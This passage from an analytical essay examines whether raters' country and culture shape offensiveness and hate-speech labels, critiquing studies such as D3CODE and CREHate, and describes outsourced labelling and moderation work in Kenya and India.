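Care of rater = average care in the rater's country + the rater's difference from that average

Each person's score is split into their country's average and their own difference from it, so someone who scores 4.5 in a country with an average of 4.2 has a country part of 4.2 and an individual part of 0.3. A one-point increase in the individual part was associated with a rise of 0.14 in offensiveness ratings, which was highly significant. A one-point increase in the country part was associated with a rise of 0.27, which was not significant (p = 0.087). For purity, the rise was 0.05 for both parts, and again only the individual one was significant.

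Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on people's own values rather than on their country's norms. But for care, the estimated country effect is larger than the individual one. It isn't statistically significant because the data cover thousands of individuals but only 21 countries, which makes the country estimate very uncertain. The p-value implies a plausible range from about zero to nearly 0.6, so the data can't show that national levels of care are unimportant.

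The paper's summary also claims that moral values play a far more important role than geography. This seems to treat the whole 39.5% individual share as moral, although that share includes everything that makes one rater differ from another. A rough calculation suggests that the moral part is small. Suppose care scores within countries had a standard deviation of one point, a generous assumption because most people score high. With an effect of 0.14 per point, care would contribute a variance of 0.14², or about 0.02. That is 1.2% of the total, compared with 2.9% for country alone. Measurement error in the questionnaire will have reduced the estimated effect somewhat, and several moral foundations together may explain more than care does, but these results don't show that moral values matter far more than country.

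Sorting raters by moral profile also did not reliably produce groups that agreed. One of the six moral clusters had a higher ratio of internal to external agreement (1.46) than any region did. Four had ratios between 0.97 and 1.05, and the last had a ratio of 0.75, meaning its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another. By comparison, six of the eight regions reached at least 1.15. The cluster with the highest ratio is also hard to interpret, because Davani and colleagues describe it in one place as scoring low on every moral foundation and in another as agreeing more than most with the moral statements.

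People answered the moral questions after reading 40 comments, many of them insulting, and this may have influenced how strongly they agreed that others deserve comfort. The analysis assumes that values shape ratings, but it can't rule out some influence in the other direction.

People may also differ in what they count as harm, even if they care equally about preventing it. One person might include only injury and threats, while another includes humiliation or a careless joke. In *PLURIHARMS*, requests involving danger to children, self-harm or crime drew higher ratings, and those involving psychological or social harm drew lower ones. If some countries give more weight to psychological harm, their raters would mark more insults as harmful. *PLURIHARMS* can't show whether this happens, because its analysis doesn't include country. The eight-country survey by Jiang and colleagues can't settle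 it either, because a ranking shows only which harms people consider worse. Two countries could produce the same ranking even if one considered half the list harmless.

### Cultural distance in CREHate

Researchers can also check whether raters from countries with more similar cultures give more similar labels. Lee and colleagues used an index of cultural distance based on surveys by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on scales such as individualism. The index squares the difference between two countries' scores on each scale, adjusts for how much countries vary on that scale, and averages the results. Zero means identical scores, and about 1 is an average distance.

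Among CREHate's five countries, pairs that were further apart culturally tended to agree less often. Across the ten possible pairs, the correlation between cultural distance and agreement was −0.658 (p = 0.039). The table shows four of the pairs.

| Countries | Cultural distance | Posts with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 0.144 | 83.7% |
| United States and Britain | 0.446 | about 82.5% |
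| Britain and Singapore | 3.484 | about 77% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 2.178 | 74.0% |

The correlation mostly reflects Singapore's distances from the other four countries, which range from 2.178 to 3.842. No other pair is more than 0.458 apart, so the correlation is effectively a comparison of the four pairs that include Singapore with the six that don't.

The index wrongly predicts at least one comparison among the pairs that include Singapore. It places Singapore closer to South Africa than to any other country, yet Singapore's labels agreed least with South Africa's. The index is little better at predicting agreement among the other pairs. Australia and the United States are almost identical on it, at 0.015, but their labels agreed less often than those of the United States and Britain.

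The p-value is also misleading because it treats the ten pairs as independent, although each country appears in four of them. If one of the five countries had unusual labels for a reason unrelated to culture, there would be a one-in-five chance that it also had the unusual culture scores. Singapore's separate recruitment platform could be such a reason. The correlation is consistent with an effect of culture, but researchers would need data from many more countries to show one.

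### Similarity to the United States and individualism

D3CODE covers more countries, but its results on culture seem to contradict each other. Davani and colleagues found that raters from countries more culturally similar to the United States tended to give lower offensiveness ratings. Ratings fell by 0.96 for each point on their similarity index, but this was not significant (p = 0.18). Without China, ratings fell by 1.54 per point, which was significant (p = 0.005).

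China fits the pattern worst because it differs greatly from the United States but gave the lowest ratings of all. The result becomes significant only when China is removed. The Chinese pool was unusual in other ways too, but the result still needs to be confirmed with new data.

Countries with more individualistic cultures on Hofstede's scale gave higher offensiveness ratings (p = 0.009). This seems to conflict with the finding that countries resembling the United States gave lower ratings. The United States is one of the most individualistic countries on the scale, so countries that resemble it would be expected to be fairly individualistic too, and therefore to give higher ratings.

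Both results could be true if the researchers entered all six of Hofstede's scales into one model. The coefficient for individualism would then describe differences between countries that were alike on the other five scales, and hardly any are. Individualistic countries also tend to treat hierarchy differently from others, for example. With 21 countries and six related scales, adding or removing one scale can easily change a coefficient's sign. Davani and colleagues don't discuss the contradiction, and they leave individualism out of their list of cultural traits that go with greater sensitivity.

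The rest of that list, which includes a dislike of uncertainty and a focus on the short term, is also difficult to use. The paper reports that countries scoring higher on "femininity" gave higher ratings, but later describes these countries as having more distinct gender roles, when femininity on Hofstede's scale means less distinct roles. The coefficients don't help, because they can't be in rating points per point on Hofstede's scales, which run from about 0 to 100. The coefficient for short-term orientation is 8.57, but the rating scale is only four points long.

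### Local slurs and targets

Local knowledge is a better-supported explanation than broad measures of culture. The country of origin is known for every CREHate post outside the older American collection, so we can check whether raters had more trouble with foreign posts. The table shows how often raters answered "I don't know".

| Origin of the posts | Australian raters | British raters | Singaporean raters | South African raters |
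|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Britain | 5.8% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Singapore | 8.8% | 10.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| South Africa | 14.0% | 12.5% | 7.6% | 4.3% |

All four groups used the answer least on posts from their own country. Australians were almost three times as likely to use it for South African posts as for Australian ones. Differences between platforms can't explain this pattern, because the comparison is between the same group's answers to different posts.

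The South African posts confused outsiders the most, but pairs of countries gave them the same label 78.5% of the time, more often than the Australian posts (72.9%) or the British ones (74.9%). Much of that agreement was on posts both countries considered harmless. The overlap between two countries' "hate" labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.66 for the South African posts and 0.80 for those from the older American collection.

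These figures imply that, on average across countries, raters labelled about 31% of the South African posts as hate, compared with about 44% of the Australian ones. Yet Lee and colleagues had chosen both sets to contain the same mix of votes from two local raters. Raters from other countries may have missed insults that South Africans would recognise. But the 31% average includes South Africa's own panel, which may also have been more lenient than the two local raters who voted first.

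Individual posts don't always fit the theory. One British post used a slur for Travellers. Most raters in Britain, Singapore, the United States and South Africa called it hate, but most Australians did not. Singaporeans are unlikely to know the word better than Australians do. They may have worked out that it was an insult from the rest of the sentence, which mocked someone's education. With five votes per country, the difference may also have been chance.

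Knowing more about a post can also make raters more lenient. A Singaporean post complained that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude and called it "kinda sickening". Most Australian and British raters labelled this hate, but most Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans surely knew who Malays are, but they may have heard such complaints often enough to think them ordinary. Another possible explanation is that few of the Singaporean raters can have been Malay, since only about 5% of them were Muslim and nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim.

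## Whether a shared written guideline removes the differences

Most of the experiments so far asked raters for their own opinions, or for something close to them. Clients of outsourcing firms usually want prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply a policy whether or not they like it. On this view, a Kenyan and a Canadian who have understood the same guideline should produce the same labels, and any differences come from inadequate training rather than culture.

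This objection is the best reason to think that country differences matter little in commercial labelling, and it is compatible with everything D3CODE found. Davani and colleagues write that if one group finds more content offensive, that doesn't mean moderation policies should differ for that group. But the objection assumes that a written rule leads raters from different countries to the same labels, and there is surprisingly little evidence that it does.

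### One sentence of definition in D3CODE

Half of D3CODE's raters saw a note defining extremely offensive language as "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language", used with fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. Davani and colleagues measured regional differences separately for raters who saw the note and those who didn't. They used an F statistic, which compares the spread between the regions' averages with the spread expected from chance alone. F would be about 1 if region made no difference. It was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it.

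Subtracting the 1 expected by chance from each F value leaves 17.95 and 14.22, a fall of about a fifth. F is based on squared differences, so the gaps themselves would have shrunk by only about a tenth if the two halves were otherwise alike. The largest gap between any two regions, 0.39 rating points, would fall to about 0.35.

Even that small improvement may be due to chance. By a rough calculation, two halves of this size with identical instructions would have F values that differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. The paper reports no test of the difference.

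Davani and colleagues also added a variable to their model for whether each rater had seen the definition. The regional effect barely changed (F went from 31.47 to 31.54), and they take this as further evidence that a definition doesn't remove the differences. But if half the raters in every region saw the definition, the variable is balanced across regions and can't account for the gaps between them, so the effect would barely change however well the definition worked. A better test would be whether the gaps were smaller among the raters who saw it. The F of 15.22 is more useful, because it shows that regions still differed clearly among people who had all read the definition.

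That sentence is much less detailed than a commercial guideline, though. It defines only the top point of a five-point scale, so raters had to decide for themselves what separates a 1 from a 2. They received no examples, training or feedback. The researchers also asked everyone whether they perceived the comments as offensive, so even the raters with a definition were giving an opinion.

One of D3CODE's most divisive comments shows how much the definition leaves to the rater's judgment. The commenter calls a man a hypocrite and a child predator and challenges "trumpers" to defend him. Even with the definition, a rater has to decide whether "child predator" is a hurtful word meant to insult or an accusation that may be true. Most raters in Latin America, Oceania, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian Cultural Sphere found the comment offensive, and most in the other four regions didn't, though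 each regional majority consists of only a handful of people.

### What a detailed guideline did in one country

The British experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that a longer guideline would reduce disagreement much more than a short one. Detailed criteria raised agreement beyond chance from 0.20 to 0.78, while a short definition did not raise it.

The instructions differed in content as well as length. Röttger and colleagues asked the group giving their own opinions to ignore what others might find hateful. They asked the group with detailed criteria for "objective judgments", told them to disregard their own feelings, and gave them a link to the full criteria. The group with the short definition saw the same question and a two-part test, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group or its members.

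People given the short definition and people giving their own opinions did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Apparently those with the definition read it and then used their own judgement. If D3CODE's raters did the same, its definition had little effect on ratings in any country, and the experiment provides almost no evidence about what a proper guideline could achieve.

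The detailed criteria cut disagreement between pairs of raters from 26.1% to 6.3%. All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, so this result doesn't show whether the criteria would also narrow a gap between countries. D3CODE's variance shares, in the first row below, can illustrate the problem.

| Effect of an imagined guideline | Individual part | Country and region part | Country and region as a share of the two |
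|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 39.5 | 3.6 | 8% |
| It cuts both parts by three-quarters | 9.9 | 0.9 | 8% |
| It cuts only the individual part | 9.9 | 3.6 | 27% |

In both of the lower rows, raters in a mixed pool would agree far more than before. But in the last row, the national tendencies remain the same. They would still shift the labels of a large dataset if all its raters came from one country, and the higher agreement score would make people less likely to suspect them.

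A shared guideline may reduce the differences between raters without removing them. Röttger and colleagues cite Sap and others, who found racial bias in hate speech labels and showed that targeted instructions reduced it but did not eliminate it. Röttger and colleagues add that guidelines always have gaps, which raters fill with personal judgement, so they recommend a diverse pool even when the client wants everyone to apply one rule.

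No published experiment appears to have repeated the British comparison with raters from several countries. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run with two countries, three sets of instructions and 20 people in each group, which makes 120 raters labelling the same 200 posts. Researchers could measure the gap between the countries under each set of instructions and see whether the detailed criteria narrowed it.

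### Guidelines that raters in several countries have shared

In two other studies, CREHate and Multi3Hate, every rater read the United Nations definition of hate speech and some examples before starting. The countries' labels still differed often. In Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues found that all five countries' labels matched on only 44% of the memes. They might have matched even less often without the definition, but this is unknown because neither study included a group that worked without it.

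The examples may not have helped much, because Lee and colleagues took them from posts that had received the same label in all five countries in a pilot study. Such posts are good for showing raters what the task is, but they don't cover the cases where raters needed help.

Agreement within each country also suggests that these instructions worked more like a short definition than a detailed rule. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 in the two studies, while the British raters reached 0.78 on a similar statistic. The British raters also had harder material, since all their tweets had divided earlier raters.

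DIASAFETY-CC comes closer to outsourced work, because Ajayi and colleagues gave their trained volunteers the original dataset's guideline. The new labels still differed greatly from the originals. Whether or not country was the reason, giving new raters the same guideline clearly doesn't guarantee that they will apply the same standard as the original raters. Even the three Nigerians, who had the same guideline and the same kind of training, often disagreed with one another.

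One of the dialogues shows a gap in the guideline. A user claims that there are no Black people in jail because the police execute every one they see, and the chatbot replies that this is "a genius argument". The original label was "safe", but all six new raters chose "unsafe". Under the guideline, a reply is unsafe if it agrees with a toxic message, so the label depends on whether the praise is sincere. Four of the six wrote that the bot agreed with or supported the user, or called it racist for what it had said. A fifth thought it amplified a stereotype about police officers, and the sixth, who was Indian, also objected to its agreement. Whoever chose "safe" may have heard sarcasm. All of them could have been following the guideline, because it has no instructions for recognising agreement.

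### Words that leave the decision to the rater

The guideline for DIASAFETY-CC defines a toxic statement as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw's definition, which Davani and colleagues quote, is almost the same. To apply any of the three adjectives, a rater needs standards that the definition doesn't supply.

Raters could disagree about whether the comment "Typical. You people couldn't organise a queue." is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. How rude it seems depends on how bluntly strangers normally talk to one another where the rater lives. Whether it is disrespectful depends on who "you people" are and what respect they are owed, so a rater might accept the remark if it is about a bus company but object if it is about the elderly. "Unreasonable" is even harder to judge because it depends on what the rater already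 believes. Someone who has waited an hour for a bus may find the complaint fair.

The last part of the definition requires raters to predict how other people would react. A rater in Manila could predict whether the comment would drive away a typical Filipino, a typical user of the website or a typical American. If the guideline doesn't specify which, two raters with identical views about the comment can still label it differently.

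A client can replace adjectives with tests that need less judgement. The United Nations definition, as Bui and colleagues quote it, does this in part by listing religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender. But the list ends with "other identity factor", which raters still have to interpret. One of CREHate's South African posts says that the EFF is not a political party but a terrorist organisation. A rater has to know that the EFF is a party, and then decide whether supporting a party counts as an identity factor. Caste might come under "descent", but a rater who has never thought about caste may not make the connection, and one who has may not know whether the client had it in mind.

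Longer guidelines leave fewer decisions to raters' judgment, but they don't eliminate them. Röttger and colleagues mention that a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's moderation guidelines in 2021, and that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation. Raters also have to remember a long guideline or find time to look things up.

Some guidelines deliberately require local knowledge. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German hate speech dataset for which raters received a detailed definition and attended a presentation and discussion in person. The instructions stressed that protected groups and stereotypes in a German context may differ from those elsewhere, and the dataset was meant to cover Austria and Switzerland too. All raters must apply the same rule, but applying it requires recognising German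 stereotypes. A rater in Nairobi could learn to do that, but would need more than a translation of the guideline. A rater who missed a stereotype because they had never encountered it would look careless.

When raters disagree despite a guideline, their labels alone don't show whether they read the same rule differently or relied on different rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. It proposes recording the guideline along with the label, and finds only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that made raters name the rule they were applying. If two countries' raters disagreed about the bus comment, such a record could show that one group had used a rule on insults and the other a rule on nationality, so the client would know which rules to rewrite. It would also show which labels were not based on any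 rule.

### Screening, check items and discussion

Clients choose their raters as well as giving them a written guideline. The best-known account of how a developer chose its raters, now more than four years old, is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI. It describes the making of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test.

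To test applicants, the researchers labelled a set of prompts and replies as sensitive or not, then measured how often each applicant agreed with them. They did the same for rankings of replies by quality. They looked for roughly 75% agreement on both, though this was not a strict cutoff. They also scored applicants' own answers to delicate prompts, and asked them which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. Those who passed received training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

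Only 19 of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, about four people (22%) said they were Filipino, four (22%) Bangladeshi and three (17%) American. The other contractors' nationalities are unknown, so the survey shows that the pool was international but not in what proportions. The Filipinos in it had agreed with OpenAI's researchers about what is sensitive, so their labels are weak evidence of how other Filipinos would have labelled the same text.

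Screening of this kind can nearly erase a difference between countries without changing how any rater judges. Suppose that the average strictness of raters in two countries differs by 0.39 rating points, D3CODE's largest regional gap, and that people within each country vary with a standard deviation of 0.82, as D3CODE's individual share implies. The client's standard matches the average in the more lenient country, and the client keeps only applicants within half a point of it. If strictness follows a bell curve and the test measures it accurately, about 46% of applicants pass in the lenient country and 41% in the strict one. Among those who pass, average strictness differs between the countries by only about 0.05 points.

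So a client may be right that its Indian and American raters label alike, even if Indians and Americans in general do not. The pass rates are so similar that the client might never notice its test was selecting like-minded raters. This calculation covers only general strictness. People who pass could still react differently to a particular slur or compliment, especially if the test didn't include one like it.

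Screening did not obviously make OpenAI's raters agree more with one another. By the company's own figures, the screened contractors agreed on which of two replies was better about 73% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test, agreed about 77% of the time. These were judgements of overall quality, not offensiveness, and the two groups did somewhat different work.

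Check items keep screening raters after work has begun. Davani and colleagues describe their five harmless comments as a test of whether raters shared a common understanding of offensiveness, so the comments tested more than attention. One wrong answer was enough for removal, so a careful rater with a 5% chance of finding any given comment slightly offensive would have had about a 23% chance of failing (1 − 0.95⁵).

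In Multi3Hate, three of the four check items were examples that raters had read at the start, each with an explanation of why it was or wasn't hate speech. Raters had to get at least two of the three right. A rater who disagreed with the explanations would pass by answering from memory but could fail by giving their own view.

Clients may also have raters discuss their disagreements, which is often called calibration. In three of the 11 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, the creators resolved disagreements through discussion, an expert's decision or an expert-led group. Discussion can improve a dataset, since people misread posts and can learn from one another. But afterwards the record shows agreement, whether the minority was persuaded or just gave way to the person in charge.

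It is hard to find out how developers do any of this now. OpenAI scored so poorly on the data questions in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index that outsiders probably know more about the people who rated InstructGPT than about those who rate the company's current models. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, mainly about warning workers of disturbing content. They note that non-disclosure agreements make it hard for researchers to learn how companies' published principles reach the employees who deal with contracted workers.

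### Sharing a judgement and predicting one

Suppose the client considers the bus comment offensive, and two raters label it offensive. One of them agrees with the client. The other reads it as ordinary grumbling but labels it offensive because the client always marks "you people" that way. Both pass every check item, and their labels count the same in any agreement statistic.

For comments like this one, the client has no reason to care how the raters differ. It wanted its policy applied and both applied it, so the referee comparison holds. The difference appears with comments that the guideline and training examples didn't cover. If someone writes "Your lot are always first at the buffet", the first rater can rely on a judgement that resembles the client's. The second has to guess, and may look for a pattern (a phrase for a group, followed by a complaint) that the client never meant as a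 rule. Or the second rater may do better, having studied the client's decisions more closely. High agreement on familiar comments doesn't show which rater will do better on new ones.

Whether raters have learned to predict the client's answers matters more if the client treats the labels as evidence about people. A company might report that raters in 20 countries approved its chatbot's replies. If the raters had all learned to predict the company's answers, their approval would show that the company had trained them successfully, but not whether the replies are acceptable in those countries.

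A client could find out by asking raters, before they see the guideline, whether they personally find each comment offensive. After training, the same raters would label the same comments by the rules. A rater probably shares the client's judgement where the two answers match, and is applying a rule they don't agree with where the answers differ. The order matters because people who know the expected answer may adjust their opinions to fit it. Some may also come to believe the rule after months of applying it. Qian and colleagues list shifts in belief among the effects earlier studies have found in people who work with harmful content.

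Raters would have to trust that their first answers couldn't count against them, and platforms give them little reason to. Qian and colleagues describe how quality scores can decide which jobs a crowdworker is offered and how many, while Amazon Mechanical Turk has no matching system for workers to rate clients. Workers do extra work to protect their scores and sometimes game the system. A worker in that position has good reason to give the answer the client expects, and very little reason to mention that people in their own country would read the comment differently.

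## What is known from outsourced labelling in Kenya, the Philippines and India

Unlike crowdworkers, who choose their own tasks, employees of an outsourcing firm label whatever the firm gives them, and a supervisor checks their work against the client's guideline. Researchers and journalists have studied these employees mainly by interviewing them. The interviews show in some detail how a client's rules reach workers in Nairobi or Bangalore, and what happens when a worker doesn't understand one. But they contain very few labels, so they are weak evidence of how often workers and clients would have disagreed.

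### Moderating posts and labelling data

Content moderation and data labelling are different jobs, though accounts of outsourcing often treat them as one. A content moderator decides whether a post may stay on a platform under its policy. A data labeller sorts text or images into categories so that a client can train an AI system. If a moderator removes the comment "Typical. You people couldn't organise a queue." by mistake, its writer may complain and the platform may put it back. A labeller who wrongly marks the same comment as hateful adds a mistake to a classifier's training data, among thousands of correct labels, and the writer never finds out.

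Moderation and labelling jobs overlap because platforms also use moderators' decisions to train automated detection systems, as Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. They found 17 major firms doing moderation or labelling across 43 African countries, mostly for North American and European clients. They also surveyed 81 workers in a project run jointly with the African Content Moderators Union, but the main findings concern contracts, pay and overwork rather than how workers choose labels.

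This distinction limits what we can learn about AI from the interviews. Most of the Kenyan workers interviewed were moderators, and most of the Indian workers labelled pictures of roads. Only a few accounts come from people who labelled offensive text to train an AI system.

### From the client to the worker

For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 data annotators in India, found through a recruitment agency, as well as ten managers in six countries and 12 AI practitioners who used labelled data. The study describes who checks whose work, but it doesn't cover judging insults, since most of the annotators marked up images for self-driving cars.

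| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels items by the guideline, up to a daily target (65 images, for one annotator) |
| Quality analyst | Checks every label from four or five annotators (250 images a day in the same job) |
| Senior quality analyst or team lead | Rechecks a random sample and passes questions upwards |
| Project manager | Makes a last check before delivery |
| Client | Accepts or rejects the labels, and can change the rules |

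An analyst who checks 65 images in a nine-hour day has about eight minutes for each, and one who checks 250 has about two. Two minutes may be enough to check whether someone has drawn a box round a pedestrian. But checking the label on a doubtful comment takes about as long as choosing it, so an analyst at that pace would probably let most plausible labels stand.

Some projects pass through an additional company before they reach the labellers. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is an ethnography (a study based on watching people at work) of two labelling centres in India. Data Futures, a company in Bangalore, won the contracts and passed the work on to centres like these in smaller cities and towns.

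Annotators send questions up the same chain. Wang and colleagues found that a question reached the client only if the annotators, quality analysts and team lead couldn't settle it themselves, and that the answer came back down through the project lead. This is sensible for software crashes, but when a rule is unclear, a team lead in India decides what an American client meant, and the client never learns that anyone asked. A team in another city could settle the same question differently. Most of the 12 practitioners had little idea who their annotators were or how firms trained them.

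Training can have a similar effect. Annotators usually got a few days of instruction before each project, but firms sometimes skipped it to save time, and people who joined halfway learned by sitting next to a colleague. A team can pass on its own reading of a rule this way without writing it down. Its members would then agree closely, and the client might take this as proof that the guideline was clear.

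### Labelling toxic text for OpenAI

The best-documented case of outsourced labelling of offensive text is the work that the outsourcing firm Sama did for OpenAI. Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco and a large office in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, is based on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four Sama employees, who spoke anonymously. Perrigo doesn't explain in the article how he found them.

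From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label, many of them describing sexual abuse or violence in detail. OpenAI wanted the labelled examples to train a detector of toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. Around three dozen workers worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

If the teams were equal in size, about a dozen Kenyans labelled the hate speech, which is few for material that would help shape a product with millions of users. If D3CODE's variance shares applied, how strict a team that size was overall would have depended about as much on which people Sama assigned as on their being Kenyan. Those shares don't come from Kenyans or from people applying a client's rules, so the comparison is only illustrative.

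Three Sama employees told Perrigo that they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but a Sama spokesperson said the figure was 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

| Passages per shift | Time for each passage | Total passages that $150,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes | about 93,000 |
| 150 (workers, lower figure) | 3.6 minutes | about 200,000 |
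| 250 (workers, upper figure) | 2.2 minutes | about 333,000 |

The last column uses the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama and OpenAI's estimate of the contracts' final value. Sama's figure fits "tens of thousands" of passages better than the workers' figures do. The workers' figures would fit if two or more people labelled each passage, which is common, but Perrigo doesn't report how many did. At the highest labelling rate, someone reading about 240 words a minute couldn't finish a 1,000-word passage in the average time available, and would miss anything later in the passage that changed its meaning.

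The junior labellers' pay depended slightly on accuracy and speed. Perrigo reported that they took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44, about 9% more, if they exceeded every target. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74, for all workers on the project. Accuracy presumably meant agreement with the quality analysts, who checked the junior labellers' work. If so, the bonus gave labellers a reason to guess what the analyst would choose, whatever they thought of the passage themselves.

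In early March 2022, one labeller met a case that the rules did not settle. She was reading an erotic story in which a villain rapes Robin, Batman's sidekick. Robin plainly does not consent at the start, but later he begins to respond. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the passage as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. The reply may be missing simply because Sama had decided in February to end the project and delivered its last labels in March.

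In this case, the labeller was able to ask the client a question, and did so instead of guessing immediately. The case is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because someone in California could easily have been just as unsure about consent in that story. We don't know which label she eventually chose, or how many of her colleagues labelled similar passages without asking.

### Kenyan moderators and other people's posts

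Kenyan moderators often judge posts from countries they have never lived in. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) is based on interviews with 23 people. Fourteen were current or former moderators of Swahili (Kiswahili) posts at outsourcing firms in Kenya, and the others were creators, lawyers, campaigners and one employee of an American platform. Elswah doesn't explain how the interviewees were chosen.

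The workers who had moderated for Meta applied the same policies to every user, and reviewed English posts from all over the world as well as Swahili ones. One recalled posts from Norway, the United States, Tanzania, South Africa and Zimbabwe, and having to decide on every English post that arrived. The moderator doesn't mention being able to answer that they didn't understand a post, as raters could in D3CODE. Without that option, a guess about a Norwegian joke would have been recorded the same way as a confident decision.

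Elswah's interviewees talked most about Tanzanian Swahili. Firms in Nairobi had hired only Kenyans, apart from a few people with family ties in Tanzania, although some words have very different meanings in the two countries. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a Tanzanian's greeting to a friend for a remark about the friend's sexuality.

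A former moderator said that when moderators asked the quality analyst for help with such posts, the analyst, who was also Kenyan, often didn't know either. The analyst would tell them to make a decision and raise the matter at the next training session. If the decision was wrong, the moderator still lost marks. Over time, the moderators picked up some Tanzanian and Congolese usage by themselves.

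This arrangement makes mistakes shared by the moderator and the analyst very hard to notice. If both read "shoga" in the Kenyan way, the analyst confirms the wrong label and the accuracy score stays high. Somebody must have caught some of these errors, because moderators lost marks for them, but Elswah doesn't say who.

Penalties may also bias moderators' decisions when they are unsure. If a firm deducts more marks for leaving hate speech up than for removing a harmless post, a moderator who can't understand a phrase can protect their score by removing the post. A dataset built from such decisions would make Kenyan moderators look stricter about Tanzanian speech than they are. Elswah doesn't report how firms weighted the two errors, so we can't tell whether this happened.

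Moderators had little time to investigate. They reported handling hundreds of posts a day, and one had a daily goal of 1,000, which allows 29 seconds per post in an eight-hour day. Elswah writes that moderators working at this speed often looked at only part of a post before deciding. Their employers also forbade them to discuss the posts or the policies with friends or family, so they couldn't ask a Tanzanian friend about a puzzling phrase.

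Some policies do vary by country. A moderator who reviewed TikTok videos told Elswah about khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant. At the start of the project, moderators had to tag it as a drug in videos from Tanzania but not in those from Kenya, where it is a cash crop. Because the same moderators labelled khat differently depending on the country, their labels don't show what they thought of it themselves.

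### What became of Sama's work for Meta

Sama also moderated content for Facebook, from 2019 according to Elswah's interviewees. In January 2023 it announced that it would give up moderation and all work with text to concentrate on labelling images and video. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Meta moved the moderation to another firm, Majorel, which recruited new staff instead of hiring the people Sama had laid off. The laid-off moderators sued Meta and both firms.

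The change of contractor may have affected moderation decisions as well as jobs. Moderators had learned Tanzanian usage on the job, which had lowered their scores somewhat, and the new recruits presumably had to learn it too. High turnover would cause the same loss of knowledge more gradually. The managers Wang and colleagues interviewed said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months.

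Sama kept labelling data for Meta until 2026. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that in April of that year, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta gave notice that it would end a large contract. Most of them worked on that contract.

The 1,108 workers can't all be counted as judges of hate speech, because the contract included labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses and Sama had said three years earlier that it was giving up text work. TechCabal mentions workers who moderated data as well as labelling it, so some of them may have judged offensive material, but the article doesn't give numbers for each kind of work.

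Contracts that can end at short notice may also discourage workers from disputing a rule. When Sama cancelled the OpenAI project, it told its staff that it wanted to protect them from the material. One recalled answering that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs. People who depend on a client for their income could lose work by telling it that its definition of hate speech makes no sense, though Perrigo's interviewees don't describe having wanted to.

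### When Indian workers disagree with a rule

In the clearest Indian example of a disputed rule, an annotator whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had labelled the grass beside roads. The client rejected his work because he hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, though the guideline hadn't asked for this. He pointed out that the car's software keeps 30 centimetres away from any object it detects, so where there was a fence, the ground behind it made no difference. His superiors dismissed the argument as laziness.

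He was probably right about the fence, and he had a physical fact to point to. A labeller who thinks the bus comment is harmless grumbling has only an opinion, which would be much easier to dismiss. If firms treat objections about gravel this way, they seem unlikely to treat objections about insults any better. But this is a guess based on a different kind of work, because none of the annotators in the study describes making an objection about insults.

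Another annotator said her team tagged objects that fitted none of the client's categories as "no class", which did not mean that the label was right. She said, "It's like the criteria from the client up to their liking." She seems to have separated her own judgement from the client's rule without much difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that annotators rarely questioned the power of managers and clients over how they understood the data. Only one of the 25 reported that a client had adopted a suggestion of his, for a magnifying-glass icon in the software.

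The study can't show whether the other annotators agreed with the rules or just followed them. The interviewers worked for Google, which buys outsourced labelling, so annotators may have been polite about clients. They may also have had no strong views about how to label a pavement.

Firms reported accuracy of around 98% after all their checks. That may well mean 98% of the labels were correct for images of traffic lights, but for comments it would mean only that 98% matched what the checkers thought the client wanted.

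Neither Wang and colleagues nor Elswah describes how workers learn American slurs, politics or sexual norms. The annotators' general training lasted two to four weeks and mostly covered tools and procedures. They then had a few days of training on each project. If labelling hate speech works similarly, workers have a few days to learn another country's insults. They may not be able to look up the ones they missed, because the annotators' employers blocked every website they considered irrelevant to the work.

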